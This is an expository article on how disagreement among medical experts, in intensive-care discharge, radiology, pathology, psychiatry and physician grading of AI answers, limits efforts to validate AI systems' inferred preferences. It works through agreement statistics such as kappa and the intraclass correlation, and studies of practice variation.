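# Expert disagreement as a limit on validating inferred preferences

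## What it means to check inferred preferences against experts

An inferred preference is a system's estimate of what experts value and how they make trade-offs, learned from their decisions, ratings or comparisons. Developers check the estimate by giving experts new cases and counting how often the system's answers match theirs. The experts' answers serve as the reference standard, meaning the answers counted as correct. This works well enough when the experts agree, but when they disagree, someone has to choose whose answers go into the standard, and the system's score depends on that choice.

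Suppose a hospital trains a system on several years of discharge decisions by its intensive-care doctors, and then tries it on patients who arrive afterwards. One of them came off the ventilator eighteen hours ago. She is awake, her blood pressure holds steady without drugs, and she needs a little oxygen through a nasal tube. The system recommends moving her to a general ward. One senior doctor agrees. Another, just as senior, would keep her for one more night. The system has matched one expert and missed the other, and nothing in her chart shows which of them was the proper test. (A member of staff quoted in *A qualitative exploration of the discharge process and factors predisposing to readmissions* called the discharge decision "really a judgment call".)

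In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues had eleven consultants from one Glasgow intensive care unit rate the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). They trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from another database. The models often disagreed, most of all about patients who had left intensive care alive, where their agreement was only a little better than chance. A developer with only one consultant's ratings could not have seen this disagreement.

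### How a system infers preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning works from a log of decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number for how good each action is in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. In the standard model, which Kang (2026) sets out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, an expert in state s picks action a with probability

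exp Q(s, a) / (sum of exp Q(s, b) over all available actions b)

where Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever is likely to follow. The expert usually takes the better action and wavers when two are close. Fitting the model means adjusting the reward until the predicted choices resemble the logged ones. In one application, which *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes, researchers inferred a reward for taking patients off ventilators and setting their sedation. It had three parts, one of which penalised vital signs that left the normal range or changed suddenly.

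Two features of this model matter for validation. Many rewards fit the same behaviour. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add to the reward Φ of the present state minus the discounted expected Φ of the next one. Kang proves that the expert's choices do not change at all. The log reveals which action looked better than its alternatives at the same bedside, but not how much of the appeal was immediate and how much lay in what the doctor expected to come next. A system could therefore reproduce every decision and still have the reward wrong. The error would surface only when circumstances changed, say when the general ward acquired better monitors and the same transfer began to lead somewhere else. (Economists get round this by fixing the reward of one action in every state in advance, which helps only if someone knows that reward.)

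The model also assumes a single expert, whereas a hospital log mixes the decisions of dozens. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. It fitted a reward to everybody's decisions, discarded the half of the patient histories that departed furthest from it, and fitted again. That is sensible if the departures were mistakes. But it would also discard the decisions of a doctor with an unusual but defensible policy, and the second reward would appear to fit better because those decisions were missing.

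Ratings carry more detail than yes-or-no decisions. The Glasgow models were given six readings, including heart rate, blood oxygen and doses of adrenaline, and the weight of each reading differed between consultants. But turning a rating into a decision requires an extra assumption. Sylolypavan and colleagues equated an A with discharge within the hour, while noting that not every patient rated A left that soon. Two doctors may also mean different things by a B.

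Pairwise comparisons avoid the trouble with scales. The expert sees two options and picks one, which is often much easier than writing out an ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The usual way to turn the picks into values is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B))))

v(A) and v(B) are the values the expert places on the options. If they are equal, the expert picks A half the time. If v(A) is higher by 1, the expert picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. The fitting procedure looks for the values that make the recorded picks most probable. It can recover only the differences between values, because adding ten to every value doesn't change the probabilities. The method extends to whole courses of treatment. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic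 Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns from comparisons between patients' trajectories, which relaxes the assumption that the logged doctors acted near-optimally.

This formula can give the same result for a firm split among experts as for one expert who wavers. Suppose 100 doctors each compare the same two plans once, and 73 choose A. The fitted difference is about 1. It is also about 1 if a single doctor makes the comparison 100 times and chooses A 73 times. The two cases can be distinguished only if the data include who gave each answer.

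### Testing on new patients

In a prospective validation, the developers finalize the system, then collect new cases and compare its answers with experts' decisions. The experts must not see the system's answers before deciding, because they might defer to them.

*Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 398 patients in a Turkish intensive care unit. One of the two systems, a GPT-4 version of ChatGPT with instructions drawn from discharge guidelines, matched the doctors' decisions on 87.2% of patients. The doctors decided without seeing its output. ChatGPT had not learned from these doctors' decisions, so the study measured agreement rather than how well it inferred their preferences. The same design could be used to test inferred preferences.

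Easy cases account for much of that figure. Of the 157 patients who were not discharged, 96 were on a ventilator, while none of the 241 discharged patients were. A rule that discharged everyone not on a ventilator would have matched the doctors' decisions for 84.7% of patients. Among borderline patients, who needed neither a ventilator nor drugs to support their blood pressure, ChatGPT's agreement with the doctors fell to 77.6%. Two senior doctors might well disagree about these patients, but the study compared each answer with the decision the patient's own doctors had made. When ChatGPT disagreed with that decision, the study could not show whether ChatGPT was wrong or whether another senior doctor would have agreed with it.

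### Whose preference, and at what moment

"What the doctor prefers" can mean at least four things, and the correct answer for the woman who came off the ventilator may depend on which one is meant.

Checking inferred preferences against experts can mean comparing them with the decision a particular doctor makes on a particular day. Hospital logs record such decisions, but the circumstances of the day also influence them. In *Intensive Care Unit Physicians' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, 47 of 64 physicians called bed availability an important factor in discharge. A doctor might send a patient to the ward on Tuesday because the unit is full, when the same doctor would have kept her on Monday.

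Checking an inferred preference against an expert can mean comparing it with a doctor's stable policy, the answer the doctor would give most often if they saw the same case on many different days. An expert's self-consistency, meaning how often they repeat an answer, can be poor. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave survey participants, who were not transplant surgeons, the same choices about who should receive a kidney on ten occasions over two weeks, and found that their responses shifted. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method that tries to account for such variation by estimating each person's stable opinion, or "primary label", and scoring a system against it.

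The profession's majority view is a third candidate. A majority's preferences can be inconsistent even if every member's are consistent. Suppose three doctors rank three patients for one free bed. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two put A ahead of B, two put B ahead of C, and two put C ahead of A. No set of Bradley–Terry values can reproduce this cycle, so a system that represents preferences with such values must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong, however good its data.

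Finally, inferred preferences can be checked against what experts would endorse after deliberation. In a Delphi study, panellists answer in repeated anonymous rounds, see the group's earlier answers and may revise their own. The 27 intensive-care specialists in *Delphi study to derive expert consensus on a set of criteria* settled on 28 discharge criteria over five rounds, with a threshold of 90% agreement. These criteria are the specialists' considered view of how discharge ought to work, but the same specialists might depart from them late at night when the unit is full. A system that had learned from their logged decisions would then score badly against the criteria.

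None of the four is the true preference that the others approximate. An assistant that drafts one doctor's orders should presumably follow that doctor's stable policy, while a discharge rule for a whole hospital should more plausibly follow the majority or the deliberated view. Problems arise when a study trains on one of the four and tests on another without reporting the difference.

### Measuring agreement

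Interrater agreement is how often, or how closely, different experts give the same answer to the same case. Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of cases on which two answers coincide. It flatters anyone who deals with lopsided cases. Suppose two doctors each see the same 100 patients, each decides to treat 20, and they agree on 80. That sounds respectable. But two doctors who picked their 20 at random would both treat a given patient with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both decline with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they would agree on 68% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the doctors have filled:

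kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The modest figure is fair because the doctors must have agreed to treat only 10 patients, and each treated another 10 whom the other would not have treated. If each had treated 50 of the 100 patients and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

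Correcting for chance agreement can change how well a system appears to perform. In *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (2025), Wu, Shirley and colleagues trained a model on 17,852 admissions to predict safe discharges and compared it with physicians' decisions on 1,986 later patient-days. They reported 84.5% agreement, but their table of matches and mismatches gives a kappa of only about 0.28. Physicians discharged patients so rarely that a rule of never discharging anyone would have agreed with them 89.5% of the time.

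Kappa misleads in the other direction when nearly every answer is the same. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants judged whether a model's advice would have influenced their own decision. All of them gave the same answer in 91.7% of cases, but Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, was −0.028, nominally worse than chance. When answers vary this little, chance agreement is close to 1, so a few mismatches lower kappa sharply. Kappa is safest to read alongside the percent agreement and the share of cases in each category.

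For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters + leftover variance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) will be lower for a set of very similar patients, even if the doctors rate no more erratically. It also depends on whether it is calculated for one rater or for the average of several. In *Comparative Performance of AI Models and Clinicians in Evidence-Based Cardiovascular Disease Management*, six experts scored answers for accuracy, with an ICC of 0.755 for a single expert and 0.949 for the average of all six. The second figure can be calculated from the first as 6 × 0.755 / (1 + 5 × 0.755). It is higher because averaging partly cancels out the experts' idiosyncrasies.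 The 0.755 is the relevant figure for a hospital that consults one doctor at a time.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

These statistics measure how much experts disagree but don't separate the kinds of disagreement. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about unwanted variability in professional judgement, provides the most widely used terms for them. Level noise is a difference in general leniency, as when one doctor discharges patients more readily than another. Pattern noise is an expert's individual reaction to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in the same expert's judgements from one day to the next.

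A small example separates level from pattern. Two doctors rate three patients' readiness for discharge out of ten.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Doctor B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Doctor A is more lenient than Doctor B by two points on average. Each doctor's average is one point from the joint average of 5, so the squared level noise is 1. The gap also varies by patient. Doctor B rates Patient 1 two points lower than Doctor A does, Patient 2 four points lower, and Patient 3 the same. After the average gap is removed, each doctor's rating differs from the patient's average by one point on Patients 2 and 3 and by zero on Patient 1, so the squared pattern noise is 4/6, or about 0.67. The two add up to 1.67, which is the average variance of the ratings within a patient. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes,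 2024) gives this rule as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². The sum is also the part of the ICC's denominator that does not come from the cases.

The table also contains occasion noise. Doctor B's 2 for Patient 2 may be a settled opinion or the result of a bad night, and one round of ratings cannot show which, so Wahid and colleagues count occasion noise as part of pattern noise. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer and has sent every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram since. If the same doctor rushes another patient through because the clinic is running late, that is occasion noise. The review loosely equates pattern noise with one doctor's inconsistency over time, but the doctor in the farmer example is consistent and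 differs from colleagues.

The word "noise" suits an institution that wants the same decision whoever is on duty, but it suits a system that is meant to learn what an expert values less well. Sibony and Sunstein themselves write that pattern noise reflects individuals' values, preferences and tastes, which are what such a system has to learn. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves "noise" for slips and unclear instructions, and treats disagreement that stems from personal beliefs and experience as signal. On that view, occasion noise can mostly be discarded, whereas a stable pattern may be a preference, or may be a habit like the one about farmers. A test that shows each expert each case once cannot separate stable patterns from passing ones, let alone preference from habit. If the system and Doctor B differ over Patient 2, the test cannot show whether the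 system misread B's values or B was tired.

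## How much experts disagree about the same case

If several experts judge the same material twice, without seeing their first answers the second time, researchers can compare how often the experts disagree with one another and how often they contradict themselves. This can separate a doctor's settled opinion from a judgment made on a bad night. Few studies include a second round of ratings. Radiologists and pathologists have run several that do, partly because scans and slides are archived and look much the same a year later.

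### Radiologists reading the same scans twice

At Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010, Abujudeh and colleagues had three experienced radiologists reinterpret 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports, half of which the radiologists had written themselves. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016), the new reading differed in some major way from another person's report 26% of the time, and from the radiologist's own earlier report 32% of the time.

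Taken literally, the radiologists disagreed with themselves more than with their colleagues. That can't be the underlying pattern. Suppose that radiologist 1, reading a certain scan on many different days, would call it abnormal with probability p₁, and radiologist 2 with probability p₂. Two readings by radiologist 1 differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and likewise for radiologist 2. One reading from each differs with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

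disagreement between the two = their average disagreement with themselves + (p₁ − p₂)²

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.5, the radiologists contradict themselves 18% and 50% of the time, an average of 34%, and contradict each other 50% of the time. The 16-point difference between 34% and 50% is (p₁ − p₂)², or 0.4². A square is never negative, so when colleagues read the same scans independently, they must disagree with each other at least as often as they disagree with themselves on average. The Massachusetts result must reflect chance or the different scans in the two halves. It still suggests that the squared term was small, in which case most of the disagreement between colleagues would have been occasion noise, which a single radiologist produces alone.

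With breast density, by contrast, the disagreement looks like level noise, a stable difference in where each radiologist draws the line. Radiologists sort mammograms into four classes, from A (almost entirely fat) to D (extremely dense). In *Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software*, three radiologists classified the same 992 mammograms and then reread 250 of them. They chose the same class again 78.4%, 84.8% and 62.8% of the time. Nearly all the changes were to a neighbouring class, so weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, stayed between 0.82 and 0.87. But the most consistent radiologist put 5.5% of the women in class D and the least consistent put 17.9% there, so the two must have disagreed about whether at least 12% of the women belonged in that class. Occasional fatigue is unlikely to produce a gap that large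 over 992 mammograms.

The amount of disagreement a study finds depends heavily on which experts it recruits. *Inter-observer agreement in visual analogue scale assessment of percentage breast density* had 12 experienced readers estimate the percentage of dense tissue in 120 mammograms. After the researchers converted the estimates into density classes, kappa averaged 0.66 over all pairs of readers but ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 between pairs. A study with only two readers could have reported either extreme. One pair's estimates differed by 28.58 percentage points on average, and another's by 0.76. For one mammogram, two estimates were 67.75 points apart.

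Experts can give similar results on average and still disagree about individual patients. *Screening mammography* describes a programme covering 54,808 women in which two radiologists read every examination. The first readers put 34% of examinations in the lowest density class and the second readers 35%, but both readers chose that class for only 28%. So among the examinations that at least one reader placed there (34 + 35 − 28 = 41%), the other reader agreed about two thirds of the time. Many radiologists took turns as first and second reader, so differences between lenient and strict individuals could also have averaged out within each role. A developer who checked only whether a system assigned the classes in the right proportions would miss both the disagreement about individual examinations and any differences between radiologists.

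In the earlier studies that Brady tabulates, disagreement rates vary several-fold with the task. Two observers had major disagreements over 5–9% of plain X-rays from emergency departments. For CT scans of cancer patients, readings conflicted in 31–37% of cases, and the conflicts could have changed treatment in up to 23%. Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" for many of these conflicts, because "error" implies that a correct answer existed and that the radiologist should have found it. Overlooking a tumour that a surgeon later removes is an error in this sense. A disagreement over whether a breast is "heterogeneously" or "extremely" dense is harder to call an error, because the boundary between the two categories is a convention.

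### Breast biopsies

Pathologists face a similar continuum. Breast tissue ranges from benign through atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (cancerous cells still confined to the milk ducts), to invasive cancer. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) tested how consistently practising pathologists classify this tissue. Three internationally recognised specialists first diagnosed 240 biopsies independently. All three agreed on 180, and they settled the other 60 in discussion. Then 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 of the biopsies, one slide per patient, which gave 6,900 readings.

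The pathologists matched the specialists' consensus in 75.3% of readings. They matched it 96% of the time for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for DCIS, but only 48% for atypia. They called 35% of the atypia readings benign and 17% something worse. One atypia slide went to 27 pathologists, of whom 9 called it benign, 13 atypia and 5 DCIS, so about half matched the specialists. But two of the 27 picked at random would have agreed with each other only 35% of the time. Agreement with a reference standard is different from agreement between colleagues, and is often higher.

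The overall 75.3% depends on the choice of slides. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included a lot of atypia, 30% of the set against 4–10% of biopsies in practice. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports an estimate that, with the same pathologists and the ordinary mix of biopsies, the consensus would confirm 92.3% of single-slide diagnoses. By the same estimate, it would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, mostly because benign biopsies are so common that even the few misread as atypia outnumber the true cases.

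Disagreement was also partly predictable. Pathologists matched the consensus in 81% of readings they rated easy and 62% of those they rated difficult. Those who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched it 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. The second gap could reflect skill or conventions that busier pathologists share with the specialists. Elmore and colleagues note that they had no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predict what happens to patients any better than the participants' do.

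*Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017) adds a second round of readings, in which pathologists from eight states read the same 60 slides again at least nine months after the first. The table lists how often they repeated their own diagnosis, as quoted in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, beside the rates from Elmore and colleagues.

| Diagnosis | Matched the specialists' consensus | Repeated own earlier diagnosis |
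|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% |

Pathologists agreed with a consensus of three specialists about as often as they agreed with their own earlier diagnoses. This can happen because a consensus is steadier than one person's reading. A pathologist who finds invasive cancer 96% of the time, with independent errors, will find it on both of two occasions only about 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96). For atypia, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only slightly more than half the time. If a system infers preferences from diagnoses like these and disagrees with a pathologist about atypia, much of the apparent failure may be due to the pathologist's own inconsistency.

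### Psychiatric diagnoses

The field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, were also test–retest studies, but a different clinician did the second interview. Agreement is harder to reach this way than when rereading a slide, because the patient may describe things differently the second time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) summarises the results for 23 diagnoses. Kappa ranged from "very good" (0.60–0.79) to below 0.20, and was 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry.

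If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30 of the same 100 patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that only about 15 patients received the diagnosis from both. The clinicians in the trials had written criteria to follow, so a manual doesn't guarantee agreement. Because the clinician and the occasion changed together, the trials also can't show how much of the disagreement came from the clinicians and how much from changes in the patients.

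### Physicians grading AI answers

Judging whether an AI system's answer is good enough is closer to stating a preference than the examples so far, in which experts looked for something in the patient. The largest body of such judgements comes from HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions. In its data, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, which physicians mark as met or not met. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

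That sounds better than breast pathology, but "met" was by far the commoner answer, at 77.0% of judgements. Two graders who ignored the response and said "met" 77% of the time would agree on 64.6% of cases by luck (0.77² + 0.23²). The real physicians agreed on 77.5%, so

kappa = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

The calculation treats every case as having two graders, which was true of 94.1% of them. The rest had up to five, and larger groups are more likely to disagree. Counting pairs of graders instead gives a disagreement rate of 22.0% and a kappa of about 0.38. Chance-corrected agreement was only a little better than for major depression.

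Borgohain and Mariathas then fitted a model that divides the variation in these labels among the physician, the criterion and a residual for everything else. Physicians' general leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual, which they equate with pattern noise plus occasion noise. They conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

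However, the residual can't all be disagreement, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose several physicians apply one criterion to 100 responses, 77 responses meet it, and every physician marks every response correctly. The physicians agree completely, but the labels still vary from response to response, with a variance of 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. Neither the physician nor the criterion explains any of this variance, so all of it would end up in the residual, and real differences between good and bad answers would look like noise.

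The published figures allow a rough correction. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the squared difference between two physicians' labels is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is the disagreement rate, 0.22. The average squared difference between two labels on the same case is also twice the variance within the case, so that variance is about 0.11. This covers every kind of disagreement between physicians, including differences in leniency. Disagreement can therefore explain at most about 0.11 of the 0.148 residual, and at least a quarter of the residual must come from real differences between the answers. Disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of the total variance in the labels, rather than the 84% or so implied by the paper's reading. That is still most of the variance, so the paper's conclusion holds in a weaker form.

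There is some evidence that the disagreement reflects preferences. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to apply each criterion in their own way, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half. This suggests that physicians hold personal standards for particular criteria, and that these standards matter more than their overall leniency. But no physician graded the same case twice, so HealthBench can't be used to measure how consistent each physician is. Borgohain and Mariathas speculate that inconsistency within physicians might make up 20–40% of the residual, an estimate they borrow from the rereading of atypia slides.

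### Missing information and medical ambiguity

The paper's most useful result is that physicians disagreed most when a conversation lacked information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled many of the HealthBench conversations as having no real uncertainty, reducible uncertainty (the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously), or uncertainty because medicine itself had no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases with these labels. Disagreement was 13.2% where there was no real uncertainty, 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer, and 28.0% where the uncertainty was reducible.

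A plausible explanation is that graders imagine different patients when a case leaves out details. If a user asks about chest pain without giving an age, one physician may picture a student with a strained muscle, and another a 60-year-old smoker. They may then grade the same advice differently even if they would agree on how to treat each patient. Such disagreement would be weak evidence of what physicians value. One of the studies in Brady's table tested the effect of context more directly. Five experienced radiologists read a set of X-rays without any clinical information, then read them again with it five months later. Their agreement improved modestly, and their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%.

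However, the HealthBench uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison did not adjust for which criterion physicians were judging. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about whether a response sought enough context, compared with 19.2% of cases about hedging. Conversations with missing information presumably include more of the context-seeking cases, so part of the effect may come from the criterion rather than the uncertainty.

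The finding about ambiguity also does not show that doctors agree on treatment when a case is ambiguous. The physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion, not choosing a treatment. Two physicians who would treat an ambiguous case differently can readily agree that a response admitted the uncertainty.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, also asked the experts why they had disagreed. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other problems. They used eight five-point scales, including ones for empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples.

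The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every scale. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087, for how clearly the response stated its limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was widest on the most dangerous subjects. The mean absolute deviation was 0.602 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those about self-harm, and 0.461, the lowest, for those about ADHD. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 have a deviation of 0.44, so the psychiatrists were typically about a point apart on all subjects, and somewhat further apart on suicide.

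The lowest ICC was largely due to one rater, psychiatrist C, who gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, C explained that only responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI, not a professional, had earned a high score. A was satisfied if a response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. C was therefore applying a rule, hundreds of times, rather than scoring carelessly. The low ICC does exaggerate the disagreement, though, because a rater who gives nearly every response the same score leaves little variation on which raters can agree.

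A said that avoiding harm came first. B cared whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. B also told the interviewers that there is no objective test for a good response. C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues argue that these are coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging them produces a score none of the three would endorse.

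The evidence is persuasive for boundaries but thinner for the other scales, because the account of each philosophy comes from one interview with one psychiatrist, held after the ratings, when people are inclined to give tidy reasons for what they did. None of the psychiatrists rated a response twice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement was stable. The paper also describes the two harm scales inconsistently. In one place 5 is the best score, and in another higher scores mean more harm. C gave the highest ratings on both scales, so C was either the most worried of the three about harm or the least, depending on which description is right.

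### Thirty specific questions

An experiment on almost the same subject found much higher agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-generated users at various levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot confirmed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Agreement reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, compared with an alpha of 0.147 over all scales for the three psychiatrists in the other experiment.

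Any two clinicians disagreed on only 17% of ratings, compared with about 72% expected by chance. The three clinicians were not unanimous on 25.3% of ratings, slightly more than the 22.5% in HealthBench, but the raw percentages understate how well they agreed. Each rating had three clinicians rather than two, and they spread their answers fairly evenly over four categories, so chance would have produced far less agreement than in HealthBench.

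The clinicians used VERA-MH, a scoring system from the mental-health company Spring Health. They filled in a form with 30 items about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts, rather than judging in general how safe the chatbot was. Fixed rules turned their answers into one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The clinicians also trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations.

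It is tempting to conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement was an artefact of vague scales. Part of it probably was. Pathology has a parallel in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, where pathologists learned to judge whether the share of tumour cells carrying a certain protein exceeded a fixed cutoff. They repeated their own answer 95.9% of the time at a cutoff of 1% and 91.4% at a cutoff of 50%, whereas pathologists rereading atypia managed 53%. (The comparison flatters the training, since these pathologists reread their samples on the second day and not after nine months.)

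But the form also removed some questions on which experts might have disagreed. The VERA-MH rules classify a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI as suboptimal, with low potential for harm. Psychiatrists A and C could both have applied that rule correctly and given the same score, even though A would still have thought the reminder unnecessary and C would have thought it essential. The form's developers had already settled the matter, after consulting clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. High agreement on such a form is therefore good evidence that clinicians can recognise the listed behaviours, but weak evidence that they want the same things from a chatbot. A system that learned from their ratings would mostly learn the preferences of whoever wrote the rules.

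Other differences between the two studies could account for some of the gap. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, as did the researchers. The simulated users ranged from no risk to immediate danger, which gave the clinicians obvious differences to agree on. The clinicians also read whole conversations, whereas the psychiatrists saw a single reply. A fair test would have the same clinicians rate the same conversations twice, once using their own judgment and once using the form. If they agreed only when using the form, their disagreement without it would come from applying different standards rather than noticing different things.

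Even with the form, the most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. This is partly because a single harmful item gives a whole dimension the worst rating, so two clinicians who differ only over whether one question was direct enough can give opposite ratings. Each conversation was rated by one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have dissented in about a third of the 113 two-to-one splits, but this happened in only 7. That pattern suggests that some of the remaining disagreement came from how people applied the rules, which more training might reduce, rather than from conflicting views about how to treat a suicidal person.

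## Why different decisions may not reflect different preferences

Doctors in neighbouring towns can treat similar people very differently for reasons other than what the doctors value. In the early 1970s, John Wennberg directed a regional health programme in Vermont. Mahar reports in *Braveheart* that Wennberg's hospital data showed 70% of children in the town of Stowe had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, compared with 20% in Waterbury, ten miles away.

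Tonsillectomy was not the only treatment that varied. Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, found wide differences between neighbouring communities in the care people received and in what it cost. Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, explain that the researchers divided Vermont into 13 areas, based on the hospital each town's residents used most, and compared operations, admissions and spending per head. Most of their measures varied widely, although the populations were much alike, and the areas that spent more did not have lower death rates. Wennberg and Gittelsohn attributed the variation to doctors' uncertainty about when a treatment was worth using.

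If a developer fitted a reward to the tonsil operations in the two towns, it would place a higher value on surgery in Stowe. That could be correct if Stowe's doctors cared more about sparing children repeated infections and less about the risks of an operation. But they might have weighed those things as their neighbours did and believed that surgery prevented more infections. They might have been worse at telling which children would get better without it. Parents in Stowe might have asked for surgery more often, or the town might have had more surgeons with time to operate. Any of these would have left the same record. Practice variation, meaning differences in how doctors or regions treat similar patients, usually has several of these causes at once.

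Wennberg's later work found signs of at least two of these. In Maine, his group asked local doctors why rates of prostate surgery differed so much between communities. Some doctors operated early to prevent worse trouble later, and others operated only to relieve symptoms. The early operators were predicting that waiting would do harm, so evidence that it did little could have changed their practice without changing what they cared about. Doctors in Boston used twice as many resources on their patients as doctors in New Haven. Most of the extra hospital beds went to patients whose admission was discretionary, so a system that learned from Boston's admissions would partly be learning how many beds the city had.

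### Patients and doctors who move

A person who moves from Miami to Minneapolis keeps the same health and preferences but changes doctors and hospitals. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2016) used such moves to estimate how much of the regional variation in health care use comes from patients and how much from places. It followed a 20% sample of people over 65 on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme, from 1998 to 2008. If the variation came entirely from places, movers should have used as much care as their new neighbours as soon as they arrived, whereas if it came entirely from patients, their use of care should have stayed the same.

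It changed by about half the difference between the two places, within the year of the move. There was little trend before or afterwards, and moves to high-use and low-use regions had similar effects. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute 47% of the difference between high-use and low-use regions to patients and the rest to places. For a sense of scale, the average Medicare enrollee cost $14,423 in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis in 2010. With a patient share of 47%, someone with a typical Miami bill who moved to Minneapolis would end up costing roughly $10,400. (The model splits the difference in logarithms, and this sum ignores differences in local prices.)

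The design can work even if movers are sicker than people who stay put and move because they are ill, but not if trends in their health depend on where they come from and where they go. If people whose health was about to fail tended to choose Miami, the method would attribute their extra care to Miami's doctors.

Each half also combines several factors. The patients' half includes both illness and preferences. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that recorded illness could explain about half of the patients' share, after correcting for high-use regions' tendency to record more illness. The rest could be preferences or unrecorded illness. The places' half includes doctors' beliefs and incentives, the available equipment and competition between hospitals. The patients' share also ranged from 9% to 71% depending on the kind of care. It was higher for emergency visits and preventive care, where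 patients decide whether to go, than for scans and hospital stays.

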